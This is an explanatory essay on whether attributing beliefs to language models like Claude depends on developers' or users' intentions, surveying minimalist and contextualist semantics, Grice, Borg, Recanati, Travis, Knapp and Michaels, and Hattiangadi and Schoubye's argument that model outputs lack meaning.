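# Whether attributing beliefs to language models requires developers' and users' intentions

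## What does it mean for a language model to believe something?

Large language models are computer systems that learn to predict how a text continues from a vast body of human writing. A chatbot is an application built around such a model. When a user asks Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for the capital of Spain, it outputs the sentence "Madrid is the capital of Spain", and most people would not find it odd to say that Claude knows or believes this. Philosophers call such a statement a belief attribution. They disagree about whether belief attributions are ever true of a language model, and much of the disagreement concerns intentions. A person who writes the Madrid sentence normally means something by it, but perhaps a chatbot doesn't. In that case, a true belief attribution may require someone else's intentions, or it may not require intentions at all.

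Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, begin by asking whether the Madrid sentence has its ordinary English meaning when Claude outputs it. They set aside the harder question of whether Claude means anything by it. Whether Claude believes it is a further question.

### How a chatbot comes to produce the sentence

Training has two stages, which *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) calls pretraining and posttraining. In pretraining, developers run text, often trillions of words from websites, books and articles, through a neural network, which is a web of simple calculating units whose connections have adjustable numerical weights. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point the network assigns a probability to every possible next token given the ones before it, P(tokenᵢ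 | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁). An algorithm then adjusts the weights so that the network would have given the actual next token a higher probability. Many people have written that Madrid is the capital of Spain, and the weights come to reflect that fact.

This stage produces the base model, which continues text plausibly but is poor at conversation. Given a question about Spain, it might continue with more quiz questions. Developers therefore train it further, first on sample prompts with suitable responses and then on feedback from people who rank alternative responses. Training on this feedback shifts the weights towards the kind of response that ranks well. Raters can reward truth this way, but they sometimes reward flattery too.

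When the user types the question, the chatbot's software joins it to a system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, and passes the whole text to the model. *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (Shanahan, 2024) describes two loops that turn a predictor into something a person can talk to. In the inner loop, the model produces probabilities for the next token, and the software picks a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again until the reply is complete. The outer loop alternates between the user's turns and the chatbot's.

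The draw is partly random, and a setting called temperature controls how random. At temperature T, the software in effect raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose the model gives "Madrid" a probability of 0.9 and "Barcelona" 0.1 as the first word of its reply. At T = 1, one reply in ten starts with "Barcelona", and at T = 0.5, one in 82 does. Many current chatbots also generate a stretch of reasoning before the reply, or fetch web pages and add them to the text, but the same loop still produces the model's words.

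Nobody in this story sat down to write that sentence for that user. Four parties nonetheless have some claim to matter:

- The writers of the training text meant to inform their own readers, and most of them had never heard of a chatbot.
- The developers, with the raters they hired, wanted good answers in general and chose no answer about Spain in particular.
- The user meant to ask about a certain country.
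- The model produced the words, and whether it has intentions of any kind is one of the things in dispute.

### Belief and aboutness

In ordinary English, "I believe" often signals doubt, as in "I believe it's on Tuesday". Philosophers use the word more broadly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), "belief" refers to the attitude we have, roughly, whenever we take something to be the case. Mandelbaum and Ballarini's *Belief* (2025) gives nearly the same definition, and one of its examples is that people regard it as true that Trenton is the capital of New Jersey. A person believes a proposition, which is the content that a sentence expresses. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition, which somebody else could doubt or hope is true.

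A state needs more than a content that can be true or false to count as a belief. *Are language models rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of imagining that one is head chef at a French restaurant. Nothing is wrong with the imagining if it is false, but a false belief that one is head chef is defective, because beliefs are supposed to be true. Beliefs also guide inference and action. Suppose Ana believes that Madrid is the capital of Spain and learns that the embassy she needs is in the capital. She concludes that the embassy is in Madrid and books a train there, which she wouldn't have done if she had only imagined Madrid as the capital for a novel. "Belief" here therefore means a state that has a content that can be true or false and that guides inference and action, though not necessarily at every moment. Ana keeps her belief while she sleeps, so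 the fact that a chatbot computes nothing between messages is not, on its own, a reason to deny that it has beliefs.

Something can carry information without believing anything. As Hofweber and colleagues point out, we can learn about words from a dictionary, and about the local wildlife from tracks in the snow, but the dictionary and the snow know nothing. In *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, Hase and colleagues (2021) drew the same contrast by distinguishing beliefs *of* language models, which they wanted to study, from knowledge *in* them. Shanahan accepts talk of knowledge in the bare model but finds talk of its beliefs misleading, since the model does nothing until someone puts it inside a larger system. A text-only chatbot does behave, so it comes closer to having beliefs, but it still can't walk over to a pot and check whether there is water in it. For Shanahan, the word "belief"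 has its original use in connection with that sort of checking. The need for caution shrinks as developers add images, web access, the running of code and eventually bodies. Chatbots in everyday use now have the first three, so by Shanahan's measure they are somewhat closer to having beliefs than text-only chatbots are.

Ana's belief is about Madrid. Philosophers call this aboutness intentionality, an unfortunate term because it is easily confused with intention in the ordinary sense, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* warns. A man's fear of spiders is about spiders, so it has intentionality even if he intends nothing.

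Philosophers distinguish original from derived intentionality. A road sign with "Madrid 40 km" on it has derived intentionality, since it is about Madrid only because the highway authority put it up for that purpose and drivers read it that way. The driver's thought that Madrid is close seems to be about Madrid without depending on anyone's purpose or interpretation, and so has original intentionality. Daniel Dennett rejected a sharp line between the two, on the grounds that natural selection produced the "original" sort too. The printed words "Madrid is the capital of Spain" could easily have derived intentionality, but it would take more to show that some state inside the model has original intentionality.

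### Meaning and intention

A sentence can mean something different from what its speaker means by it. Stone and Stojnić imagine a Dr. X who looks at his watch, points at Room 9 and tells a nurse, "She should receive her medication in two hours." He has Mary in mind, but Mary has swapped rooms with Jane, and his watch stopped an hour ago. The sentence meaning, given the conventions of English, where he is pointing and the actual time, is that Jane should receive her medication at seven. The speaker meaning, what Dr. X meant by the words, is that Mary should receive hers at six.

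In work from 1957 that still shapes this debate, Paul Grice explained speaker meaning through a special kind of intention. Suppose a host wants her guests to go home. She could secretly put the clock forward to make them think it is late, which works only if they don't notice. Or she could catch a guest's eye and tap her watch, intending him to realise that it is late by recognising that she intends him to realise it. This second intention is communicative. Smoke also "means" fire, in what Grice called the natural sense, but that kind of meaning involves no intention. Grice also hoped to explain what words and sentences mean in terms of what speakers mean by them, so his account casts doubt on whether a chatbot's sentences mean anything, as well as on whether the chatbot means anything by them.

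Metasemantics is the study of what gives an expression its meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, use the example "There is something in the boot". In British English a boot may be the luggage space of a car, while in Canadian English it is footwear. A dictionary can record these meanings, but metasemantics is concerned with why the word has them and which one a given utterance has. The speaker's intention might determine this, or the local convention, or the history of the word. The dispute over Claude's sentence "Madrid is the capital of Spain" is mostly metasemantic. All parties know what the sentence means in English, but they disagree about what it takes for this particular string of characters to have that meaning.

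### Four claims about intentions

Someone who objects that a chatbot can't believe anything, because it doesn't intend anything, could have several things in mind. It helps to keep four claims apart:

- (a) The text means something only if someone has the right intentions.
- (b) Someone's intentions fix which proposition the text expresses in its context.
- (c) The model has a belief only if someone has the right intentions.
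- (d) When we report a belief, someone's intentions fix the content of our report.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye defend both (a) and (b). For (a), they argue that marks and sounds have no meaning of their own. Infinitely many possible languages would assign them different meanings, so something must tie a given use to one set of conventions, and they think only a language user's attitudes can. For (b), they argue that a speaker's intention settles what an ambiguous or context-dependent sentence means, and that nothing settles it when a model outputs the sentence. "A bat is stuck in the window" could be about an animal or a piece of sports equipment. "Malik is quite tall" is true of a five-year-old who is 130 cm tall if he is being compared with other five-year-olds, but false if he is being compared with people in general. They allow a possible exception when the output depends on the user's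 prompt. If the user asked whether Malik is tall for his age, the question supplies the comparison.

The Madrid sentence depends less on context, but it still depends on which Madrid is meant, since there is one in Iowa, and on when it is said, since the Spanish court sat in Valladolid in 1603. Semantic minimalists have long argued that rather little of language depends on context the way "tall" does, while contextualists argue that most of it does.

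Claim (c) is about the model's state, not about any text. It is also ambiguous, because the intentions could be the model's own or the developers'. Hofweber and colleagues give a reason to consider the developers' intentions. They argue that pretraining selects internal states for how well they help to match the training text. A false picture of the world would not be a defect by that standard if it predicted the text better, so on their view the states are not held to a standard of truth and are not beliefs. If feedback in posttraining rewards truthful answers, the states can acquire truth as a new standard and so become beliefs. This account may leave open whether the developers' intentions matter, or only what the training actually rewarded.

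With (d), the intentions belong to whoever makes the report, usually a user. In the standard puzzle, Ava sees the planet Venus and knows it as Hesperus, but thinks "Phosphorus" names a different planet. "Ava believes that Hesperus is shining" seems true and "Ava believes that Phosphorus is shining" seems false, though both names refer to Venus. If a reporter's choice of words can affect whether a report is true, the reporter's purposes may affect it too. People also speak loosely. Shanahan sees no harm in telling a colleague that ChatGPT "thinks" she wrote some paper, because the remark helps make sense of the conversation and is far shorter than a description of the model's weights and the strings of text it produces.

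None of these claims entails the others. A tourist who reads a Spanish sentence aloud from a phrasebook without understanding it produces something meaningful but doesn't express a belief. A dog may well believe that its bowl is full without producing any sentence. Stone and Stojnić reject (a) for chatbots without crediting them with minds.

### From output to belief

The usual ground for crediting Claude with a belief about Madrid is simply that it produced the sentence. Spelled out, the argument from output to belief runs:

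1. The model outputs a sentence S.
2. S, as the model outputs it on this occasion, means that p.
3. The model produced S because it takes p to be true.
4. So the model believes that p.

Even step 1, which looks like plain observation, can be disputed. On David Kaplan's view of words, which Stone and Stojnić discuss, whether a string of letters is a given word depends on what its producer intended to repeat. Claims (a) and (b) bear on step 2, but the argument depends mainly on step 3. On the definition above, taking p to be true is the same as believing it, so anyone who grants step 3 has already granted the conclusion. Steps 1 and 2 don't establish that conclusion, as the tourist, who satisfies both, shows. With people, we supply step 3 from experience. Someone who believes that p will typically assert it when conditions favour sincerity, so we infer the belief from the assertion. For a chatbot,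 one would have to show that this regularity holds.

One can also argue that a model has beliefs without relying on what any single sentence means. On the interpretationist view, a system has beliefs if and only if attributing them explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, reason this way about a model that used the invented name "Marion Starlight" for Robespierre. The hypothesis that the model intended the two names to be equivalent explains what it wrote and what it would write in reply to further questions. They concede that no theory of belief is universally accepted.

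Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested this idea in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave a range of models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether to screen a patient for kidney disease, whether a certain player in the party game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would score higher. For each case they used 16 different prompts, some asking for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. Then they checked whether one number per case, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief, could predict the responses they had held back. They required the chance of a given choice to move steadily in one direction as the number rose, because without some such restriction a single number could encode any behaviour. For highly capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order roughly 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared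 with 50 per cent for guessing, while weaker models did much worse.

That argument has no premise about anyone's intentions. It still depends on interpreting the model's outputs, since Smolin and Wilder read "0.6" as a probability of 0.6. Evidence from inside the network depends less on such interpretation. Millière and Buckner describe how researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to detect a feature in the network's internal activity, then alter that activity to see whether the output changes to match. If editing whatever encodes Spain's capital changed both the model's answer to the quiz question and its advice on where to find an embassy, that would be evidence of a state that guides inference, regardless of the words used to express it.

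Neither kind of evidence settles whether the believer is the base model, the model within one conversation, or a persona it takes on. Smolin and Wilder let a model reason for a while, branched it into separate copies, and compared the beliefs they inferred for each. The inferred beliefs shifted meaningfully during reasoning, so what is true of the model in one conversation may not be true of the base model. The possible believers would hardly differ over the capital of Spain, but they can differ over whether to test a particular patient.

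## What divides semantic minimalists from contextualists?

Most sentences are harder to interpret than a model's answer of "0.6". Suppose a chatbot that has marked a student's practice papers outputs "Ana is ready". This might express the proposition that she is ready for the exam, or only that she is ready, without specifying for what. Semantic minimalists hold that a sentence's words and structure, with a little help from context, yield a complete proposition, while contextualists hold that they usually don't.

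Zucchi (2022), in *The debate on context sensitivity*, quotes an example from Herman Cappelen and Ernie Lepore's *Insensitive Semantics* (2005), adapted here with Ana in place of their John. Nina is discussing who has prepared properly for an exam, and she says, "Ana is ready." On another occasion, a group is about to leave a flat in heavy rain, and Nina says the same words. Suppose both conversations take place on one afternoon, when Ana has revised thoroughly but can't find her boots. Nina seems to speak truly about the exam and falsely at the door, although Ana's condition hasn't changed. Philosophers call this a context-shifting argument. If the same words can be true in one conversation and false in another while the facts stay the same, the words don't seem to have a stable content.

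Contextualists also argue from incompleteness, which needs only one conversation as an example. People are ready *for* something, so until we know what Ana is supposed to be ready for, "Ana is ready" seems to express nothing that could be true or false.

### What both sides accept

Minimalists and contextualists agree that words need some help from context. Borg and Fisher (2021), in *Semantic content and utterance context*, describe three kinds of help that nearly everyone accepts. If someone asks who is ready and the answer is "Ana", the question supplies the missing words. "I" and "here" pick out different people and places depending on who is speaking and where. Context also helps a hearer choose between the meanings of an ambiguous word such as "press", and presumably between the many people called Ana.

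The disagreement goes back to Grice, who distinguished what a speaker says from what the speaker implies by saying it. If a colleague asks whether to book Ana another tutorial and Nina answers "Ana is ready", Nina says something about Ana and implies that the tutorial would be a waste of time. Grice tied what is said closely to the conventional meaning of the words, but he also counted it as part of what the speaker means. Borg and Fisher observe that these two requirements often conflict, and much of the later debate is about which to put first. Minimalists give priority to conventional meaning, while contextualists give priority to what the speaker communicates.

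### Cappelen and Lepore's short list

Cappelen and Lepore, in *A Tall Tale*, restate the position of their book. The only context-sensitive expressions are the obvious ones, such as "I", "here", "now" and "that", which are essentially the ones that David Kaplan had listed. The list also takes in the other personal pronouns, tense and a few adjectives such as "actual", but not "ready". Once context has supplied values for the listed expressions, it has no further effect on the proposition that the sentence semantically expresses. In "Ana is ready" only the present tense is on the list, so the account of the sentence is short:

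"Ana is ready", uttered at time *t*, is true if and only if Ana is ready at *t*.

That is the minimal proposition, and it is the same in the exam conversation and at the door. Cappelen and Lepore sympathise with anyone who finds this too obvious to need defending, but they think only a small minority of the philosophers who have considered the matter would agree with them.

Cappelen and Lepore use tests to decide which words are context-sensitive. One is whether a speaker in a different context can report a remark word for word. If Sarah-Jane says "I went to Ottawa", Rich can't report this with "Sarah-Jane said that I went to Ottawa", because his "I" refers to Rich. "Ready" apparently passes this test. Suppose Nina says "John is ready" in two different conversations. Sitting in a New York café, Cappelen and Lepore report that in both she said that John is ready, and they find the report true.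 Another test is whether several remarks can be combined into one. "Yesterday John left" and "Yesterday Bill left" may both be true when said on different days, but they can't then be combined as "Yesterday John and Bill left". By contrast, Cappelen and Lepore think one can truly say that Mount Everest, the basketball player Kobe Bryant and the Empire State Building are all tall, and they conclude that "tall" contributes the same thing each time.

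These results are weaker than they look, because nobody in the café wants to know what Ana is ready for. Suppose her examiner asks how she is getting on, and someone who overheard the conversation at the door replies, "Nina said that Ana is ready." The reply seems false, or at least badly misleading. And if Ana is ready for the exam while Ben is ready for the rain, "Ana and Ben are both ready" sounds like a joke. *Moderately Sensitive Semantics* (2007) argues that the list is short because Cappelen and Lepore misapplied their own test. A minimalist can insist that the reply to the examiner is true but misleading. But if people's reactions to that reply can be wrong, so can their reactions in the café, which the minimalist used as evidence.

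Cappelen and Lepore use speech act pluralism, the view that anyone who utters a sentence says indefinitely many things, to explain why Nina seems to speak truly in one conversation and falsely in the other. Zucchi illustrates the view with a suspect who tells the police, "I'm the one who killed Smith." The police can correctly tell the press that he said he was guilty. If Smith was Swedish and this matters to the audience, they can also report that he said he killed a Swede. Similarly, Nina says in both conversations that Ana is ready, but in the first she also says that Ana is ready for the exam, and at the door she also says that Ana is ready to go out in the rain. When we judge one remark true and the other false, we are judging these additional propositions, so our judgements are a poor guide to what the sentence itself expresses.

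Various facts fix the additional propositions, including Nina's intentions, her audience and what they talked about earlier. Cappelen and Lepore also include the circumstances of whoever later reports the remark, and as far as they know, no one else does.

### Ready for what?

It remains unclear what it would be for Ana to be ready, but not ready for anything in particular. Cappelen and Lepore reply that this is a question for metaphysics. A theory of what "funny" means doesn't have to explain what makes things funny, and they think the same is true of "tall" and "ready". Their critics usually press them on "tall", so they grudgingly suggest some answers, without committing to any. Perhaps a thing is tall if it exceeds the average height of everything that has a height, or if it is tall for the kind of thing it most basically is.

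Minimalists then turn the demand for a complete proposition against contextualists. A contextualist may accept the property of being tall *for a giraffe*, but this leaves open whether a giraffe is measured to the tip of its snout or its ear, whether its neck is stretched, and whether it is compared with living giraffes or with all giraffes that have ever lived. "Ready for the exam" leaves similar questions open, since Ana might be ready to pass but not to do as well as her sister did. If a proposition is incomplete until all such questions are answered, then the contextualist's proposition is incomplete too.

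Cappelen and Lepore's minimal proposition for "Ana is ready" is just that Ana is ready, not that there is something she is ready for, or in symbols ∃*x* Ready(Ana, *x*). Zucchi explains why the second reading doesn't avoid the problem. Its negation, ¬∃*x* Ready(Ana, *x*), is true only if there is nothing at all that she is ready for. But a teacher who looks at a poor practice paper and says "Ana isn't ready" doesn't mean that Ana isn't ready for lunch.

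### Borg's formal route

Emma Borg defends minimalism in *Minimal Semantics* (2004) and *Pursuing Meaning* (2012). She is less interested in how many expressions are context-sensitive than in how a hearer gets from a sentence to its content. Borg thinks this process must be purely formal, with rules that operate on the sentence's structure and the dictionary entries of its words, much as the rules of arithmetic operate on numerals. According to Mount's (2012) review of *Pursuing Meaning*, minimalists hold that well-formed declarative sentences have contents that can be true or false, that structure and vocabulary fully determine those contents, that few expressions are context-sensitive, and that a hearer can recover the content without access to the speaker's current intentions.

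Part of the motivation for minimalism comes from psychology. As a Times Higher Education review of the earlier book explains, Borg agrees with Jerry Fodor that the mind contains modules, specialised mechanisms with no access to most of what a person knows. Working out someone's intentions can draw on anything one knows, so if understanding a sentence required working out intentions, a module couldn't carry it out.

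Words like "she" and "that" are awkward for this view. If Nina says "She is ready", who "she" is seems to depend on whom Nina has in mind. Borg (2009), in *The Place of Referential Intentions in Linguistic Content*, sets out the difficulty as an argument:

1. What some expressions contribute to a sentence depends on the speaker's state of mind.
2. To work out someone's state of mind, one has to infer the best explanation of what they do.
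3. According to minimalists, a hearer reaches semantic content by deduction alone.
4. So minimalists can't account for what those expressions contribute.

Borg accepts all three premises and denies that the conclusion follows. Nina's intention makes it the case that "she" refers to Ana, but it is no part of the content, which is simply that Ana is ready. A theory of English supplies a conditional that Borg takes from James Higginbotham. Adapted to this sentence, it reads:

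If the speaker of "She is ready" uses "she" to refer only to *x*, then the sentence, as uttered in that context, is true if and only if *x* is ready.

Someone who hears the remark through a wall can get this far by deduction. On Borg's account, he understands the sentence, although he can think of Ana only as whoever the speaker was referring to. Knowing English isn't enough to find out who that is. Mount finds this the least compelling part of the book, because the hearer supposedly grasps a proposition about Ana with no idea whom it is about. Cappelen and Lepore avoid this difficulty because they never required hearers to work out the meaning by deduction. They can let intentions into semantics for any word on the list that requires them, though Borg questions whether this fits with the rest of minimalism.

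Borg is more flexible than Cappelen and Lepore about sentences like "Ana is ready". She allows that some apparently incomplete sentences may contain a context-sensitive element, that others may be ambiguous, and that in others we may be wrong to sense that something is missing. Borg and Fisher mention a further option, a silent phrase such as "from something" after "set free", but for "ready" this faces the problem with negation. Mount concedes that the phenomenon may simply be messy, but finds so many different replies unsatisfying.

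### What contextualists put in its place

Contextualists hold that Nina says that Ana is ready for the exam, rather than merely conveying it in addition to what the sentence expresses. They also hold that context can add to or adjust the content of an utterance even when no word in the sentence requires it.

François Recanati's *Literal Meaning* (2003) describes how a hearer works out what a speaker says. Recanati calls some of the processes involved primary, and ordinary hearers are aware only of their result. One of these is saturation, which fills a gap that the words leave open. To work out what someone says with "She is smaller than John's sister", I have to determine who "she" is. Other primary processes enrich the content freely. When Nina's colleague hears that Ana is ready, he is aware of being told that she is ready for the exam, without first considering the thought that she is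 simply ready. Recanati draws from this the principle that an account of what is said must fit the intuitions of people who fully understand the utterance.

Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson reach similar results from relevance theory, which holds that hearers look for an interpretation worth the effort of finding it. Borg and Fisher explain that, on this theory, the words typically provide an incomplete outline. The hearer fills it in while forming hypotheses about what the speaker is implying, and adjusts each to fit the other. When Nina answers the question about the tutorial, her colleague takes "ready" to mean ready for the exam, partly because on that reading she has answered him. Robyn Carston, in *Linguistic Meaning, Communicated Meaning and Cognitive Pragmatics*, likewise treats pragmatics as a mental system for interpreting what people communicate. Carston has suggested elsewhere that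 what the words encode may always be less than a complete proposition.

Charles Travis goes further, arguing that words never settle, apart from an occasion of speaking, what it would take for them to be true. In his best-known example, Pia paints the russet leaves of her maple green and truly says that the leaves are green. Then a botanist calls, looking for green leaves for a study of their chemistry. If Pia offers hers with the words "The leaves are green", she now says something false. "Green" has no obvious gap like the one in "ready", so it is harder to blame a missing phrase. In Travis's view, a longer phrase wouldn't solve the problem anyway, because "ready for the exam" could also be true on one occasion and false on another with the facts unchanged. He thus agrees with Cappelen and Lepore that "for a giraffe" doesn't complete anything, but rejects their inference that "tall" was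 complete already.

Other contextualists have to say where enrichment stops. They can answer that it stops once the content distinguishes between the possibilities that matter in the conversation. If nobody is comparing Ana with her sister, "ready for the exam" is precise enough. This seems right as a description of how people talk, though Borg and Fisher suspect it will be hard to work out in detail.

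Jason Stanley offers a compromise in which sentences can contain unpronounced elements that context fills in, much as it determines who "she" refers to. His evidence includes sentences such as "Before every exam, Ana was ready", which naturally means that she was ready for each exam in turn. That reading is easy to explain if "ready" comes with an unpronounced slot that "every exam" can control. Cappelen and Lepore object that the same argument would produce slots in sentences where nobody thinks there are any. If Stanley is right, context contributes a great deal, but only by filling slots that the grammar provides.

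### Does anyone need the minimal proposition?

Recanati lets semanticists keep their minimal propositions if they agree that these have no psychological reality. Cappelen and Lepore answer that speakers and hearers constantly make mistakes about each other's beliefs, interests and surroundings, and need some content to fall back on when they do. Someone who finds a note reading "Ana is ready", with no clue about who wrote it or why, can at least start from knowing that it is about Ana and describes her as ready. Borg adds that minimal content is what we can hold speakers strictly liable for, whatever else they were hinting at.

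A reader can understand something from the note without knowing its context, but that doesn't show that the reader grasps a complete proposition. A contextualist can say that the reader has an outline with a gap in it and knows what sort of thing would fill the gap. That outline would be just as good a starting point, and it would explain why the natural response to the note is "Ready for what?" Whether anybody could *believe* something with as little content as the minimal proposition is a further question.

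Cappelen and Lepore make a better argument when they attack contextualism. Contextualists say that the enriched content depends on things like what the participants remember, have noticed and know about each other. No participant knows all of this, so the enriched content may not be in anyone's mind either, and by Recanati's own standard it would then lack psychological reality. Recanati answers that what is said is what a *normal* interpreter would understand, someone who knows the sentence, its meaning and the relevant facts of the context. This protects the theory from the confusions of actual hearers, but it also means that the standard depends less on what Nina and her colleague have in mind.

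### Where words get their meaning

It is misleading to say that minimalists locate intentionality in expressions, even if contextualists locate it in speakers. Minimalists do assign complete contents to sentences, and these contents are about things, but this doesn't explain how the sentences came to be about anything. Borg says explicitly that a formal theory can specify what "London buses are red" means but can't explain why "red" means red and not blue. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, likewise separates semantics from metasemantics.

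Minimalism is a claim about semantics, and it leaves open how words get their meanings. A minimalist could agree with Grice that "ready" means what it does because of what generations of English speakers intended by it, and still hold that it now contributes the same thing to every sentence. Other minimalists might attribute its meaning to convention or to the word's causal history. On any of these accounts, the aboutness of "Ana is ready" could be entirely derived, like that of a road sign.

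If a chatbot's "Ana is ready" is an English sentence with its usual meaning, a minimalist can say that it expresses a complete proposition even if no one had in mind what Ana is ready for, such as an exam or rain. This is a reply to Hattiangadi and Schoubye's claim that someone's intentions must fix which proposition the text expresses. It doesn't address their other claim, that the text has no meaning at all without the right intentions, so minimalism doesn't establish that a chatbot's sentence means anything. Borg discussed meaning in language models separately, in a 2025 paper.

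### Context without intentions

Contextualists don't have to appeal to speakers' intentions, because how much context contributes is a separate question from what determines its contribution.

In a 1979 paper, David Lewis compared a conversation to a baseball game. A game has a score at every stage that helps determine what counts as correct play. A conversation has a similar score, which includes what the participants take for granted, which things are most prominent and how strict the current standards are. On an account like this, if the talk has been about the exam, "Ana is ready" concerns the exam even if Nina is thinking about the weather. Lewis thought that the participants may keep this score in their heads. The facts are public in that people share them, but they still depend on minds.

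Christopher Gauker gives mental states a smaller role in fixing reference. According to Borg, he thinks the reference of "that" is fixed by pointing, prominence, earlier reference, relevance, charity and position in a series. Gauker has defended a similar treatment of words like "everyone", where something must settle which people the word covers. His main argument is that hearers normally have to understand a speaker's words to know what she intends to refer to, so they can't need to know her intention in order to understand her words. Borg replies that many of the speaker's other words have fixed meanings, and that these, together with what hearers know about people, often reveal the intention.

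Borg gives a good example in favour of the view that public facts determine what a speaker refers to, before arguing against it. A woman standing with others round a red Porsche says, "That is my favourite car," while thinking of a white Jaguar parked round the corner. Any competent hearer will take her to have referred to the Porsche, and protesting later is unlikely to change that. Borg objects that a bodily movement alone doesn't determine whether someone is pointing at a dog or at its collar. Prominence doesn't settle the reference either, since a birdwatcher and a botanist will notice different things in the same field. People can even point at one person to refer to another, for instance at an employee to say something about her employer.

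Neither a private intention nor a bare gesture is enough, as the Porsche and dog's collar examples respectively show. A theorist might therefore count only intentions that the audience could be expected to recognise. Nowak and Michaelson note that some approaches weigh gestures and intentions against each other.

Stone and Stojnić argue that specific rules of English, not just prominence in general, settle what pronouns refer to, and that these rules depend on how sentences connect. "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him" has two readings. If Liz acted because of what Phil did, "him" is Phil. If the sentence only compares two things that happened to Stanley, "him" is Stanley, because the pronoun refers back to the noun in the matching grammatical position.

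There is good evidence that hearers interpret pronouns by following a rule, rather than only guessing what the speaker probably intends. Andrew Kehler gives this example: "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." With no special stress on "her", people find this odd, as though the speaker had taken Reagan for a woman. If they were looking for the most sensible intention, they would settle on Thatcher, the only woman mentioned. They don't, even when the speaker explains that she meant Thatcher. This evidence only concerns pronouns, however, and a defender of the approach would still have to find a rule that selects the exam when somebody says "ready".

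A table can combine the two questions. Its columns concern what determines context's contribution in a particular utterance, not what gave the words their standing meanings.

| | Speakers' intentions fix the contribution | Public facts fix the contribution |
|---|---|---|
| **Context contributes little** | Cappelen and Lepore; Borg | Kaplan's early work |
| **Context contributes much** | Recanati; Sperber and Wilson; Carston | Travis; Lewis; Gauker; Stone and Stojnić |

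Some of these placements need qualification. Borg is on the left for holding that intentions fix what "she" refers to, even though Borg excludes them from semantics. Kaplan held in 1977 that a demonstration, such as a pointing gesture, determines what "that" refers to, but by 1989 he thought that intentions do. He is in the top row because Cappelen and Lepore's list is essentially his, not because he argued that "ready" is insensitive to context.

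Recanati (2006), in *Predelli and García-Carpintero on Literal Meaning*, maintains that most indexicals already require an appeal to the speaker's intentions, though his use of a normal interpreter moves him towards a public standard. Relevance theorists mainly describe how hearers interpret, but those hearers are trying to recover the speaker's meaning. Travis relies on a public standard because, as Borg and Fisher report, he holds that words have on an occasion whatever semantic properties reasonable judges would take them to have. This standard is vague, since someone has to decide who is reasonable. Stone and Stojnić think that context-sensitivity is everywhere, but they share Borg's confidence that linguistic rules can deal with it.

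Hattiangadi and Schoubye belong in the bottom left cell, and their argument about "Malik is quite tall" depends on that position. The absence of a speaker leaves most sentences without a definite content only if context contributes much to content and a speaker's intention has to fix that contribution. For a minimalist who relies on intentions, the problem affects only words such as "she" and "that". If public facts fix the contribution instead, a chatbot's "Ana is ready", output in reply to a question about the exam, could be about the exam for the same reason that Nina's remark is.

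## Does text mean anything if its producer intends nothing?

Minimalists and contextualists disagree about what the words "Ana is ready" express, but both assume that there are words to interpret. The literary theorists Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels argued in "Against Theory" (1982) that there are no words without an intention. Lisa Siraganian retells their main example in *Against Theory, now with bots!* (2021). Someone walking on a beach finds the first stanza of Wordsworth's "A Slumber Did My Spirit Seal" in the sand. Then a wave washes up and leaves the second stanza behind.

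The walker might attribute the marks to an agent, perhaps a living sea or Wordsworth's ghost, or to erosion and other mechanical processes. If the cause is mechanical, Knapp and Michaels hold, the marks only look like a poem. They thought a text's meaning is just what its author meant by it, so without an author there is nothing to interpret. In the same essay, they argued that since "there is no such thing as intentionless language", a computer can speak only if it can have intentions. They left the question of whether it can to empirical inquiry.

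In 2005 Stanley Fish reached a similar conclusion about a rock that seems to have the word "help" carved into it. Fish wrote that once you learn that erosion made the marks, you stop believing they are a word. Toril Moi disagrees. Moi argues that anyone who reads English recognises the lines in the sand as words, and can't see how readers could go back to seeing mere marks unless they made themselves forget the words. Siraganian answers that Moi has already treated the lines as intentional by reading them at all. But this follows only if reading something always involves treating it as intentional, which is the point in dispute. Moi's observation isn't decisive either, because nobody denies that the marks look like English to someone who knows English.

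People began discussing Knapp and Michaels's essay again when chatbots became popular. Matthew Kirschenbaum edited *Again Theory* (2023), a *Critical Inquiry* online forum on language models that used the essay as its framework. According to Katz (2023), in *Presence in Language Learning Models*, one can say only that a chatbot's texts aren't really texts from Knapp and Michaels's perspective. On this view, anyone who finds meaning in them is under a delusion, though perhaps a pleasant and harmless one.

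Katz doubts that meaning and intention are as closely linked as Knapp and Michaels suppose. A student who writes an essay mainly intends to finish the assignment and get a satisfactory grade. Her teacher may read the essay as an attempt to imitate academic prose that fills the gaps with phrases from high school. That could well be the best reading, but the student wouldn't recognise it as anything she intended. This is a good reason not to equate what a text means with what its author intended. It doesn't show that a text needs no author, since the student did intend to write something.

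The beach is also a poor model of a chatbot. The waves have no intentions, and their marks match Wordsworth's poem only by coincidence. Either fact could explain why the marks seem to mean nothing. A chatbot's output matches English because developers trained the model on English. Samuel Wheeler's *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* suggests a closer parallel to the waves, a duplicate of a language model that comes together by accident, with no human writing in its past. The idea comes from Donald Davidson's Swampman, a molecule-for-molecule copy of Davidson that a lightning strike assembles in a swamp. Wheeler thinks the accidental model's sentences wouldn't be true, but that actual models' sentences can be, because of their designers' intentions. So even someone who agrees with Knapp and Michaels about the beach needs a separate argument about chatbots.

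### The bat, the glasses and Malik

Hattiangadi and Schoubye offer an argument that doesn't depend on accidents:

1. What someone or something outputs has a literal meaning only if it has certain intentions and other attitudes.
2. Language models don't have these attitudes.
3. So what language models output has no literal meaning.

They allow that meaning can come from another person's intentions. A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful because Carson's text was meaningful and the copier preserved it. But they think a language model's output is different.

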